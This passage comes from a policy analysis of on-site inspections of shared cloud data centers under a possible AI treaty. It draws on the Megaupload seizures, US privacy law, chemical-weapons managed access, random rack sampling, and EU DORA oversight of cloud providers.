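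TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Judge To Issue Order On Return Of User Data "Shortly"* reports that a prosecutor at a June hearing described users like Goodwin as "unsecured creditors". Judge Liam O'Grady pointed out that Goodwin wanted his data back, "and that's property, right?" Computerwoche's *Judge considers hearing on improper Megaupload seizure* reports that the prosecutor also cited Megaupload's terms of service, which told customers to store data at their "sole risk".

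In October, O'Grady asked both sides how he should conduct a hearing on the evidence. Goodwin (2012) argued that the videos were unique and that money could not replace them. He wanted the hearing to cover what the government had done to protect third parties, but the government wanted to limit it to the nature of his ownership. By the following January, Goodwin's request for his own files had become connected to the defense of Megaupload, the suspect. In *Brief of Kyle Goodwin in Response to Supplemental Brief*, Goodwin (2013) asked the judge to let Megaupload take part because the company claimed that the search warrants might rest on misleading statements.

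More than four years later, the hearing had still not taken place (Goodwin, 2017, *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin*). By then the drives were in storage with the power off, and Carpathia's new owner had warned in 2015 that many were likely to fail. The petition asked an appeals court to make O'Grady rule. The court declined, saying it did not find that he had refused to decide the matter (TorrentFreak, *Appeals Court Won't Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*). EFF has not sought to retrieve users' data since 2020. In July 2026, Twin Cities News Talk reported that Dotcom had lost another appeal in New Zealand and still faced the American charges (*Kim Dotcom Loses Extradition Appeal*, 2026).

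### How far do the police cases apply?

Both cases involved investigators gathering evidence for criminal prosecutions, and at Reston they carried equipment away. Treaty inspectors would arrive with some notice and an escort, and would need to answer only one question about one tenant, so they would seldom need to remove a server. A treaty could probably prevent a repeat of the DigitalOne seizure by letting only the provider's staff handle equipment and by forbidding anyone to disconnect hardware that other tenants are using.

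Goodwin's case is less like an inspection because Megaupload was both the suspect and the company he depended on. Goodwin lost his files because the authorities had charged Megaupload and frozen its money, not because they had copied data. In the invented building, the bank's provider is not the suspect, so the bank could carry on even if the inspectors found a banned run.

But the suspect may have customers too. An AI company could be training a banned model on some of its racks and answering a hospital's queries on others. If the inspected state shut down all 50 racks, the hospital would be in much the same position as Goodwin. The provider could also end up like Carpathia if it had to preserve the racks as evidence, and idle AI hardware would cost far more than Carpathia's servers did. An AI treaty should specify who pays for preserving the racks and how long it can last.

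In other ways, an international inspection is riskier than the police searches were. Goodwin could take his complaint to a court in the country whose agents carried out the search, but a tenant harmed by international inspectors might find that they have legal immunity. The FBI also had little reason to want a publisher's trade secrets, whereas the government that demands an inspection may be very interested in what else is in the building.

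### Counting chips and reading data

Lu's article raises a civil-liberties objection to US laws that would make cloud providers report on their customers' AI training. The objection would apply even if inspectors never touched a server. A rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, for example, would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity, along with the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses.

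Lu distinguishes usage figures, such as how much computing a customer bought and how long a training run lasted, from content, such as the training data and the model. The Commerce proposal appeared to ask mainly for usage figures, but it also depended on what a model could do. A provider might be unable to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size without looking at the content.

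The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so Lu first asks whether a provider would be acting on the government's behalf. Several courts have held that internet companies are not government agents when they choose to scan their services for child abuse images, because they have their own business reasons for doing so. Lu thinks this argument would fail if a law made cloud providers look at content they currently avoid seeing. In a treaty inspection, the provider would even more clearly be acting for the government, because the inspected state would be ordering the inspection.

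Courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud. Lu compares encryption to locking a container, and notes that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data in cases about mobile phones. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, partly because it resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment never protected. Courts are also divided on whether customers give up this protection by accepting a provider's terms of service. The three large providers do not state in their terms that they will monitor content for the police.

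Usage figures have much less protection. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally cannot claim privacy in information they voluntarily gave to a business. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, but not to the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use like the phone numbers and encrypted data like the conversation.

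Lu adds an argument from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. An order to report plain facts about computing use would probably be lawful, but an order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption probably would not be, in Lu's view, because code can be a form of speech and the order would make the provider contradict its public promises about privacy. This part of the argument is less certain, because other legal commentators hold that purely functional code is not protected speech. The best-known test, Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, ended without a ruling on the question because the FBI found another way into the phone.

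These distinctions suggest that inspectors in the United States could ask how many accelerators each account had used over three months, but could not have every tenant's storage decrypted. Lu admits that the information that is easiest to collect may be the least useful for judging the risk. That should be less of a problem in this case, since the size of a run is a large part of what inspectors want to know. But usage figures alone may not be enough to distinguish a banned training run from thousands of chips lawfully running finished models.

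Disclosing usage figures can also be harmful, even though their legal protection is weak. A foreign intelligence service would want a list of a ministry's racks, even if an American court may see that list as an ordinary business record.

### Could inspectors be spies?

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026) describes what a person could do with physical access to a colocation data center, where companies rent space in a shared building. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same buildings. Someone who can get close to a rival's racks could plant a listening device nearby or replace a component with one that sends information elsewhere. The most valuable target may be the weights of an advanced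 AI model, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

Shah and Feldman write about neighboring tenants and technicians, but an inspector beside the same racks would have some of the same opportunities. Although inspectors would have less time and be escorted, they could ask questions that a spy posing as a technician could not, such as which customer uses which rack and how the provider has wired the hall. They could also remember the answers, even if they had to leave their notes behind. A requesting state could also invent a suspicion about a building to learn about the provider's newest hardware or about another tenant.

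The article also weakens the case for keeping inspectors out. Shah and Feldman report that short-term local contractors often replace servers in these buildings, and that landlords rarely tell tenants who else is there. If a rival's employees can rent the next rack for years, excluding an escorted inspector for a few days removes only a small part of the risk. The case for exclusion is much stronger in a building that admits only vetted staff and customers, because the inspectors might be the only outsiders who enter it.

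### Limits, refusals and pretexts

Most of these objections are about how inspectors work, so a state can answer them by restricting what inspectors do, without keeping them away from the suspect's machines. It can ban them from opening or copying other tenants' data, and it can leave all the handling to the provider's staff to reduce the risk of an outage. Escorts can protect the provider's designs by choosing the route and covering equipment that has no bearing on the suspicion. To guard against spying, the state can vet the inspectors, check their instruments and keep them away from particular racks.

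American judges have faced a similar choice with computer searches. Techdirt's *EFF Files Motion To Have Court Release Seizure Warrant In Megaupload Case* (2012) quotes a court filing that cites Judge Alex Kozinski's proposal for cases in which the government will not give up the right to keep or use data outside the scope of its search. Under the proposal, the judge should either have an independent third party separate the relevant data from the rest or refuse the warrant. By the same reasoning, refusing an inspection would be legitimate when inspectors reject a limit that would still let them do their work.

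Refusing a particular step could also be justified if every way of carrying it out would cause serious harm. For example, inspectors should not switch off a server that is monitoring intensive-care patients to see what is on it. But this is a reason only to leave that server alone, or to wait until the provider has moved the hospital's work. The inspectors could still examine the suspect's racks.

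Legal duties are a weaker ground for objecting to an inspection than they first appear, because a state that joins the treaty can change its laws and require providers to change their contracts. It should do both before joining. Constitutional limits are harder to change, so the treaty needs to include them from the start. The hardest case may be a tenant that is a foreign government, since the inspected state might have no right to consent on that government's behalf.

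A state that is sheltering a banned run can make the same objections, and they may well be true. It could place the run in a building that also serves hospitals and ministries, or wait for the inspection request and then move a sensitive tenant into the next rack. It could also let the provider sign contracts that forbid inspections, then say it must respect them. Confirming that a hospital really uses hall B does not show whether the banned run is there too. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a state to use secrecy to hide a breach, but inspectors who want to test a claim of secrecy may have to ask for the information the state says it must protect.

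Inspectors can still examine the state's objection. An honest provider should usually be able to say which racks are sensitive and why, and offer other evidence about them, such as their power use. A general claim that the region contains confidential data is more suspicious, particularly if it covers the suspect's own racks. It doesn't prove bad faith, because a provider that had never prepared for an inspection might say the same thing.

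The timing of a claim is easier to check. If providers had to register their sensitive racks before any request, inspectors could see whether a claim was new. An open register would help spies, so a provider could deposit a cryptographic commitment to its list each month and reveal only the entries in dispute. The inspectors could then tell if a hospital had been listed in hall B only after the request.

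## How does managed access work, and does it suit computers?

Once inspectors are inside the perimeter, the two sides still have to agree on what the inspectors may see. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex handles this through managed access (paragraphs 38 to 50). This works fairly well at a chemical plant, where the company's secret (a new production process, say) is usually separate from the inspectors' evidence (a trace of nerve agent). In a data center, the software and data that a company most wants to hide can also be the evidence inspectors need, because they would show what the company is training.

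### What each side owes the other

Under paragraph 41 of *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitution's rules on property and searches. It may protect its national security and, under paragraph 48, confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. But it may not invoke national security or its constitution to hide a breach. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means (paragraph 42). Paragraph 49 applies the same duty to each building, container or vehicle it has shielded. The state might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

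The inspectors may use only the methods they need to clarify the suspicion, and should begin with the least intrusive ones they find acceptable (paragraphs 44 and 45). They may not keep material that proves irrelevant. Part X also bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team, which should reduce the risk of spying, although the requesting state may name an observer.

It is less clear who prevails if the inspected state and the inspectors disagree. Paragraph 48 gives the state a right to take protective measures, whereas Tucker writes that the state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspection team agrees. Under either reading, inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can describe the refusal in their final report, which has to assess how much access they received. A state that shields a great deal therefore risks a report that does not resolve the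 suspicion.

A shared cloud complicates this bargain. At a factory, the company that wants to keep a secret can usually explain what it is hiding. In the invented building, the provider could open every rack and still not know what the suspect's chips are computing. The bank whose secrets are at stake would not be part of the negotiation. A state that wanted to make "every reasonable effort" would have to get answers from the suspect as well as the provider.

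### Seven protective measures in a data hall

Paragraph 48 lists seven ways to protect secrets. The first, removing sensitive papers from offices, would work much as it does in a factory. A cloud provider might remove floor plans that name its customers and cover the names on cages and repair tickets. It should leave the rack numbers visible, because inspectors need them to count the racks.

The second measure is to shroud displays, stores and equipment. The provider could cover the wall screens in its control room and put a panel in front of an unannounced server design. It would have to keep cooling air flowing through running racks, because a sheet thrown over one could make it overheat.

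The third and fourth measures are much harder to transfer. They let the state shroud computers, log them off and turn off devices that display data. Chemical inspectors lose fairly little, because the reactor is still there and they can ask for a sample. In a data hall, the inspectors came to examine the computers themselves. Covering the other tenants' 950 racks would protect those tenants from observation and leave the suspect's 50 racks in view. If the state also covered those 50, it would hide the equipment under suspicion. Shutting the machines down would be even worse, because it would erase whatever was in their working memory.

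An AI treaty should therefore treat an administrator's screen differently from the work the machines are doing. The provider could log off the screen once inspectors had seen the records they were entitled to. The suspect's workload would have to keep running, or at least stay in a state that inspectors could examine later.

Under the fifth measure, the state can restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present or absent. For a cloud, the equivalent would be a test that reports only whether a rack is running a banned training run. Whether anyone can build such a test is a technical question, but the chemical version gives an idea of what inspectors would lose. Tucker describes the OPCW's "blinding" software, which has five levels, each withholding more of the results. At the highest level, the chemist sees only a yes or a no, and can't tell whether the match with the reference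 sample was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. If the team later wants more detail, it generally needs a second machine.

The software also doesn't report chemicals that are missing from the treaty's lists, so inspectors would have to send a suspected new agent to an outside laboratory. A yes-or-no test for AI could similarly pass a company with an unusual training method if it recognized only familiar ones. Tucker suggests instead running the full analysis in front of the inspected state's representatives. That might be acceptable for the suspect's own racks, but it would do little for a bank, which doesn't want inspectors to see its data even if a government official is watching them.

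The seventh measure, for exceptional cases, admits only individual inspectors to part of a site. At a pilot plant, for instance, the team might wait at the door while one member walks through. In a cloud, one inspector could read the assignment records on the provider's terminal and tell the others only how many racks each tenant holds. Fewer people would then learn that a ministry has racks in hall C. But the others couldn't check that inspector's work, and the inspector would need to know what to look for. In 2002, according to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing.

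The list is not exhaustive, so a state could propose measures that suit computers better. The simplest may be to replace the tenants' names in the records with numbers before anyone reads them. The inspectors could still account for all 1,000 racks and ask for the name behind a number if that tenant's usage looked suspicious.

### What a random sample can find

The sixth measure, random selective access, is the only one that lets inspectors learn something about places they never enter. The inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to examine, and can do the same with the rooms and contents of a sensitive building. Because the inspected state can't predict the choice, it can't be sure that any hiding place is safe.

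Tucker says the method works best when the spaces look identical from outside and have the same basic purpose, like a row of storage bunkers. The workshop's fictional inspection shows what can happen when the rooms differ. The government let the team into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the escorts refused access because it wasn't one of the five. If only one room had held the evidence, the team would have had a one-in-three chance of finding it. Several experts would have preferred an "informed" selection, in which the team first walks through the building with all the doors open and then picks five rooms.

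Racks in a data hall fit the first condition much better than laboratory rooms do, because they look alike even to an expert. In the invented building, the suspect uses 50 of the 1,000 racks. Suppose the inspectors have no list they trust, so they open 60 racks at random. "Opening" a rack means applying the test both sides have agreed on.

The chance that the first rack belongs to someone else is 950 in 1,000. If it does, 949 of the remaining 999 racks also belong to others, and so on for 60 draws. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives the chance of missing the suspect altogether, which is about 4%. The general formula for finding at least one suspect rack is:

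P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of racks in the building, K is the number the suspect uses, and n is the number the inspectors open. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Suspect racks among 1,000 | Racks opened | Chance of finding at least one | Other tenants' racks opened, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 96% | 57 |
| 28 | 60 | 83% | 58 |
| 5 | 60 | 27% | Nearly 60 |
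| 5 | 450 | 95% | 448 |

The method is good at finding large users but poor at finding small ones, which suits a treaty on large training runs. At 72 chips per rack, five racks hold 360 chips, too few for large-scale use, while 28 racks hold about 2,000. But if a company spread its run over many buildings, with five racks in each, a sample of 60 in any one building would probably miss it.

The main objection to random sampling is the number of other tenants' racks that inspectors open, shown in the last column. To find a suspect with 5% of the racks, they open 57 that belong to other tenants. If the 39 other tenants held equal shares of the building, about 30 of them would have at least one rack opened. Random sampling reduces how much inspectors see of each tenant, but it subjects most of the tenants to inspection.

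Inspectors could do better by using what they know about large training runs. The suspect fills one of the building's 50 network groups completely, so if inspectors opened one randomly chosen rack in every group, 50 racks instead of 60, they would be certain to open one of the suspect's. Even if the suspect had scattered its racks one to a group, giving up most of the benefit of the fast networks, the inspectors would still have about a 92% chance of opening one. Paragraph 48 doesn't prevent this, because the inspectors choose which racks to open.

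A random sample would probably be most useful as a check on the provider's list. The inspectors would first examine the 50 racks that the control plane assigns to the suspect, a step that exposes no other customer's data. They would then sample the other 950 to see whether the list was complete. If the suspect had hidden another 30 racks behind a front company, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 86% of the time. The inspectors could use a smaller sample if the list had agreed well with other evidence, such as electricity use.

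### Two conditions for the sample to work

All these figures assume that the test always detects the banned workload. If it detected the workload on only half of the suspect's racks, the 96% chance would fall to about 79%. False alarms could do more harm to the other tenants than missed detections. On average, three of the 60 racks are the suspect's. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent racks would flag about three of the other 57, so the inspectors would typically have six alarms, half of them false. They would want to look more closely at all six, and three innocent tenants would lose much of the protection the sample was supposed to give them.

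The figures also assume that nobody moves the workload before the inspectors reach it. Ammunition in a bunker is hard to move in the time inspectors take to walk there, but a cloud provider can reassign machines remotely. If the escorts knew the 60 rack numbers an hour in advance, the suspect could move the workload off the three or so racks running it, and the chance of finding anything would fall to almost zero.

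The inspectors could announce each number only once they were in the hall, or the provider could stop reassigning machines before the draw. The second option would be stricter, but the provider would need an exception for tenants whose servers fail, and the inspectors would need to see each use of it.

Neither precaution would prevent the suspect company from pausing the whole run. It could save its model, leave its chips idle until the inspectors left (normally within eight days on the chemical timetable) and then resume, which is a tolerable delay for a run that takes several months. The inspectors would have to ask why a customer was paying for 50 racks and not using them. That would be suspicious, but it would not prove a breach. Managed access is therefore much better for finding out who holds the chips than for finding out how they were used last month.

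### What practice shows

Britain tested these ideas before the treaty existed. In Hansard (1990), the official record of the UK Parliament, a defense minister said the government had completed six practice challenge inspections at its own facilities in two years. The government wanted to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, and to draw lessons for the treaty negotiations. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists Britain's later reports on two joint exercises with Germany and on others at civil chemical plants.

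Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Britain used random selective access in four trials at military facilities. Britain concluded that inspectors could effectively examine even places that store nuclear weapons without learning their secrets. A British official who presented the lessons at Tucker's workshop said that the host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He added that the host has to prepare the site carefully, and that inspectors became suspicious when the host seemed too helpful.

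These trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching cheats, because the host was a government that wanted the treaty to succeed and was testing its own ability to show compliance. They were also fairly small. Tucker puts the teams in such national exercises at about ten people, compared with 30 in the workshop's scenario. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. Inspectors interviewing cloud engineers about scheduling software could easily understand less.

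Greco also describes older techniques that might suit data centers. East Germany proposed inspections in stages, with each more intrusive stage depending on the results of the one before, and the United States tried this in two exercises. In a cloud, the team could start with the rack count and go on to power records, and might never need to open another customer's rack. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, hosts may refuse to open containers that measure less than two meters in any dimension, because the weapons it covers would not fit inside. Cloud inspectors could similarly leave out any tenant with too few chips for a banned run. That would spare most small tenants, provided that inspectors could rule out that several of them were working together.

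There is far more experience with routine inspections of chemical companies, which check declared plants and do not require any suspicion. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Britain receives about ten inspections by the OPCW each year, most of which end without unresolved issues. Company secrets have several protections:

- Officials escort the inspectors, and site staff take any samples.
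- The company reviews the draft report and can ask for changes to sensitive passages.
- Officials check that the inspectors' hard drives are erased before they leave, and that they take no documents without the company's consent.
- Unauthorized disclosure of the information in Britain is generally a crime.

A cloud inspection could copy all of these with little change. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspect a breach and ask for more information. A cloud provider would find this advice hard to follow, since nearly everything in its halls belongs to customers whose privacy it has promised to protect. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by setting standard protections for other tenants in advance. Inspectors would then have no reason to treat their use as suspicious, and could concentrate on any extra secrecy the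 state requested for the suspect.

Routine inspectors also check a plant's records, comparing the chemicals it bought and made with what it used, sold and threw away. If records are missing, or the company has not given enough access to rule out banned production, they can record an "uncertainty". The UK government says that this is very rare and that it suggests to all treaty members that the country is not complying. The company may also face prosecution. This gives hosts a strong reason to offer alternative evidence instead of refusing access. A cloud version of the records check could compare the chip-hours a building could supply with those the provider billed to tenants, used itself or left idle.

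No state has tested managed access in a real challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no state had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, and no request has become public since. States have had occasion to request one. In February 2026, the Washington research institute FDD (2026) noted that member states had not started a formal OPCW investigation of Russia, which five European countries had accused of using chemical weapons. In March, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a milder procedure, asking Russia for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote to the OPCW again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

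The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*), so the voting rules are not the obstacle. Tucker suggests that states hesitate to request one for political reasons, to protect their intelligence sources, or because they fear an inspection in return. A state may also doubt that inspectors would find anything. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW expert, told RFE/RL it was an open question whether a challenge inspection could reveal the production of small quantities. A large AI run should be easier to find than a few grams of poison, but the political reasons would apply equally to AI.

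Bertha argues that long disuse weakens the tool, because expectations for the first inspection keep rising and a disappointing result could discredit it. Practical arrangements are also incomplete. By May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of its 193 members had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Inspectors generally serve at most seven years, which makes it hard to keep specialist skills, although the OPCW can now rehire some of them. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty, and its specialists' knowledge would go out of date much faster.

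Frequent routine visits to large data centers could reduce the risk that an AI treaty's challenge inspections go unused. Providers and inspectors would have practiced managed access many times before anyone made an accusation, so a challenge inspection would be a less dramatic step.

### What arms-control specialists wrote about AI in 2026

Mark Daley's essay *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) proposed the tamper-evident cloud records and managed access described earlier. Daley mainly argues that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse in AI. Giving one side more assurance may expose valuable information about the other, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts. Better AI tools for analyzing the evidence help inspectors detect cheating, but also let them infer more about things they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents can then point to the remaining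 doubts and demand more access.

The argument about inference is especially important for the measures in paragraph 48. Removing a name or covering a screen protects a tenant only if what remains visible is harmless. A list of unnamed tenants with their hourly power use may look harmless to a person, but an AI system might identify a stock exchange from its operating hours. The rule against keeping irrelevant material would therefore matter more than in a chemical inspection, and the inspected state should insist that the analysis take place on site.

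*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often mix. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, while arms-control inspectors check whether states are keeping a bargain with each other. An inspection of a shared cloud would combine the two, because one government accuses another but private companies own the equipment and most of the secrets. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI. Interest in the precedents extends beyond American writers. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation between the United States and China to explore how far the two countries could verify AI commitments together.

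Daley's historical example suggests how negotiations over sample sizes might go. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Choosing how many racks to open would require a similar judgment. Negotiators can use the formula to calculate that opening 60 racks leaves a 4% chance of missing a suspect with 50 racks, but they would have to decide whether that is good enough, preferably before anyone has a particular building in mind.

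## How do financial supervisors inspect clouds that serve everyone?

European financial supervisors already have a legal right to enter commercial cloud data centers while other customers are using them. Banks run payments and customer accounts on machines rented from cloud providers, and supervisors want to know whether a fault or break-in at one provider could stop many banks at once. To find out, they have to examine equipment that also serves hospitals, shops and ministries.

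Until January 2025, European supervisors gained access to cloud providers mainly by telling banks to write inspection rights into their contracts. Since then, an EU law has also let them inspect the most important providers directly.

### Rights that a bank has to put in its contract

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets common standards for supervising banks, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. They covered any function a bank hands to another company, including cloud computing. Under paragraph 87, a bank outsourcing a critical or important function had to secure full access, for itself and its supervisor, to the provider's relevant premises and to the devices, systems, networks and data used for the service. As written, this access is broader than managed access under the chemical treaty.

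Under paragraph 96, auditors working in "multi-client environments" should avoid or reduce risks to another client's service, data and confidentiality, but the paragraph doesn't specify how. Under paragraph 95, auditors should give reasonable notice of a planned visit, unless there is an emergency or notice would make the audit ineffective.

Paragraphs 91 to 93 probably do more for the other customers, because they reduce the number of visits. They allow pooled audits, in which several clients of the same provider share one audit. If ten of the forty tenants in the invented building were banks and each sent its own auditors once a year, ten teams a year would walk past the other thirty tenants' racks. A pooled audit would cut that to one. A bank may also use certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies, but for critical functions it should not rely on these alone over time, and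 it must keep the right to carry out its own audit.

Cloud providers had resisted on-site audits for years. The EBA consulted on an earlier set of cloud recommendations in 2017, and one *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* describes such audits as a "red-line" for most providers because they threaten the privacy of other customers' data and interfere with the standard processes on which the service runs. A provider that sells an identical service to thousands of customers can't easily arrange a special procedure for each. The response adds that physical access has become less useful because data is increasingly spread over several facilities and even countries. It appears to have been written on behalf of banks, which had their own reasons to want lighter duties, so it is second-hand evidence of what providers thought.

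The first two objections apply fully to a large training run, but the point about scattered data applies less because the run's chips are usually close together.

The same response suggested that regulators could get around the problem by assessing a provider once on behalf of a group of banks, or by negotiating standard terms with the provider directly. The Dutch central bank had negotiated such terms with Microsoft in 2013 to make audit rights available in the Netherlands. In Singapore, the industry was moving toward a single certification against a common template, so that a provider would not have to satisfy each bank separately.

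The EBA's 2019 guidelines kept the right to go on site but let banks share audits and make some use of certificates. By then, the large providers had begun to give way. Someone interviewed by Computer Weekly before the guidelines took effect in September 2019 said the big companies now offered pooled audit information and gave regulators access, because so many of their regulated clients had pushed back that they "couldn't afford not to". The providers' red line was therefore at least partly a bargaining position. They might object to treaty inspectors in a similar way until the law left them no choice, although a team sent at a rival government's request is much more threatening than a bank's auditors.

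The law firm Pinsent Masons accepted that providers may have legitimate worries about other customers' data, and suggested that contracts could impose confidentiality duties or require someone to accompany the auditors. It also warned banks not to promise that their regulator would sign a non-disclosure agreement with the provider. Treaty inspectors would be in a similar position, so their duty of secrecy should be written into the treaty and national law, where it would protect every tenant without a separate agreement.

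For cloud services, DORA has largely replaced the 2019 guidelines. The EBA (2025) opened a consultation on new guidelines in July 2025 and published the final version on 18 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the new guidelines cover only services outside information and communication technology and leave technology services to DORA. The EBA will repeal the 2019 guidelines when the new ones take effect, but as of 1 October it had not set a date.

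### What DORA added

Article 30 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what a bank's contract with a technology provider must contain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and other contracts may not obstruct those rights. A provider therefore can't keep out one customer's auditors because it promised another customer that no inspector would enter the building.

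Article 30 also lets the bank and the provider agree on a different form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. For example, a bank might want to test whether someone could break out of a virtual machine and reach other work on the same server. A successful test could expose another customer's data or interrupt its work, so the two sides might agree to run the test on an identical server with no other customers. Article 30 does not list acceptable substitutes, so the two sides have to negotiate them.

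The direct powers apply to providers that the three European Supervisory Authorities (the EBA and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets) have designated as critical. The authorities consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important the affected institutions are, and how easily those institutions could switch providers. IBM's *One year into DORA application* gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the first designations. There were 19, and Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* names 14 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM itself. The list also includes Equinix, so supervisors can inspect a company that rents out data center space as well as the cloud companies.

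Each designated provider has a joint examination team and a lead overseer, which is one of the three European Supervisory Authorities. According to the authorities' guide to this oversight, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), the team's members come from the three authorities and from the national supervisors of the financial institutions that use the provider. National cybersecurity authorities and one authority from the provider's home country may also join. The team follows its provider throughout the year, and the provider pays the costs through fees. The guide has no legal force (EBA, *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities*, 2025), but it describes the stages of an inspection much more clearly than the law does.

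Each year, the overseers assess each provider's risks and send it a plan of the coming examinations. The provider can reply with a statement of how the plan would affect its customers outside finance and propose ways to limit the harm. Before a visit, the inspection team collects what it already knows, chooses what to examine and identifies the gaps that the visit should fill. On site, the members divide the areas among themselves and gather evidence. They write a report of the facts and preliminary findings for the provider to check, and they discuss the main findings with the provider at a closing meeting.

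Article 39 lets the inspectors enter the provider's business premises and seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. They can examine the systems, networks, devices and data that the provider uses to serve financial customers, including anything that contributes to those services. This scope is broad in a shared cloud because the same control plane assigns machines to banks and to all other customers.

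The purpose of the visit is the main protection for other customers, because the inspector is there to test the provider's controls. For example, to find out whether an engineer could change an assignment record without leaving a trace, an inspector can read the procedure and watch an engineer try it on a test account. The inspector doesn't need to open a hospital's files or even learn that the hospital is a customer.

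Article 35 adds a duty to minimize, as far as possible, the risk of disruption to customers outside DORA's scope. This duty still matters after the visit, because before the overseers adopt a recommendation, the provider has 30 days to show how it would affect those customers and to suggest remedies. For instance, a new rule on software updates might suit banks but force a hospital to take its systems offline. The hospital takes no part in this process and depends on the provider to make its case.

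The recommendations are not binding, but the provider has 60 days to accept each one or explain its refusal. If the overseers find the explanation inadequate, they publish the provider's name and the nature of the problem. National supervisors can then warn financial institutions and, as a last resort, require them to suspend or end their use of the service.

Overseers have less power outside the EU. Under Article 36, they can inspect premises there only if the visit is necessary and concerns services to EU financial institutions, the provider consents, and the country's own authority does not object. If they can't get in, they decide on the facts and documents they have, and record how the lack of access affected their conclusions. In January, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers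 could still be limited, even though the Dora list included some EU subsidiaries.

### The first year of direct oversight

The supervisors do not appear to have published an account of any on-site inspection under DORA by early December 2026. Inspections may still have taken place. The annual plans go to the providers and the recommendations are confidential, so an uneventful inspection would leave little public trace. Outsiders therefore can't yet learn how an inspection team handles a hall full of other customers' machines. Negotiators of an AI treaty could ask the European authorities for a private briefing.

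Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Designation would let financial supervisors inspect such a company only in connection with its services to finance, so it would be a poor basis for looking into a training run that has no financial customer.

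Britain has a parallel system, which put Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under financial oversight from 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). EU and British authorities had agreed in January to cooperate on overseeing critical providers, according to Business Quarter. Two friendly jurisdictions with similar laws still needed a formal agreement to coordinate, and states that suspect each other of cheating would need a far more detailed one.

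### How different is a challenge inspection?

The table compares a DORA inspection with a challenge inspection on the chemical model, applied to a shared cloud.

| | DORA inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reasonable notice, unless it is impossible or would defeat the inspection | The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
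| The operator's cooperation | The provider is under examination and must cooperate in good faith | The provider may be a bystander, and the suspect is its customer |
| What inspectors look for | Weak controls | A banned workload that someone may be hiding |
| Who the inspectors are | Staff of EU authorities and national supervisors | An international team that excludes nationals of the two states in dispute |
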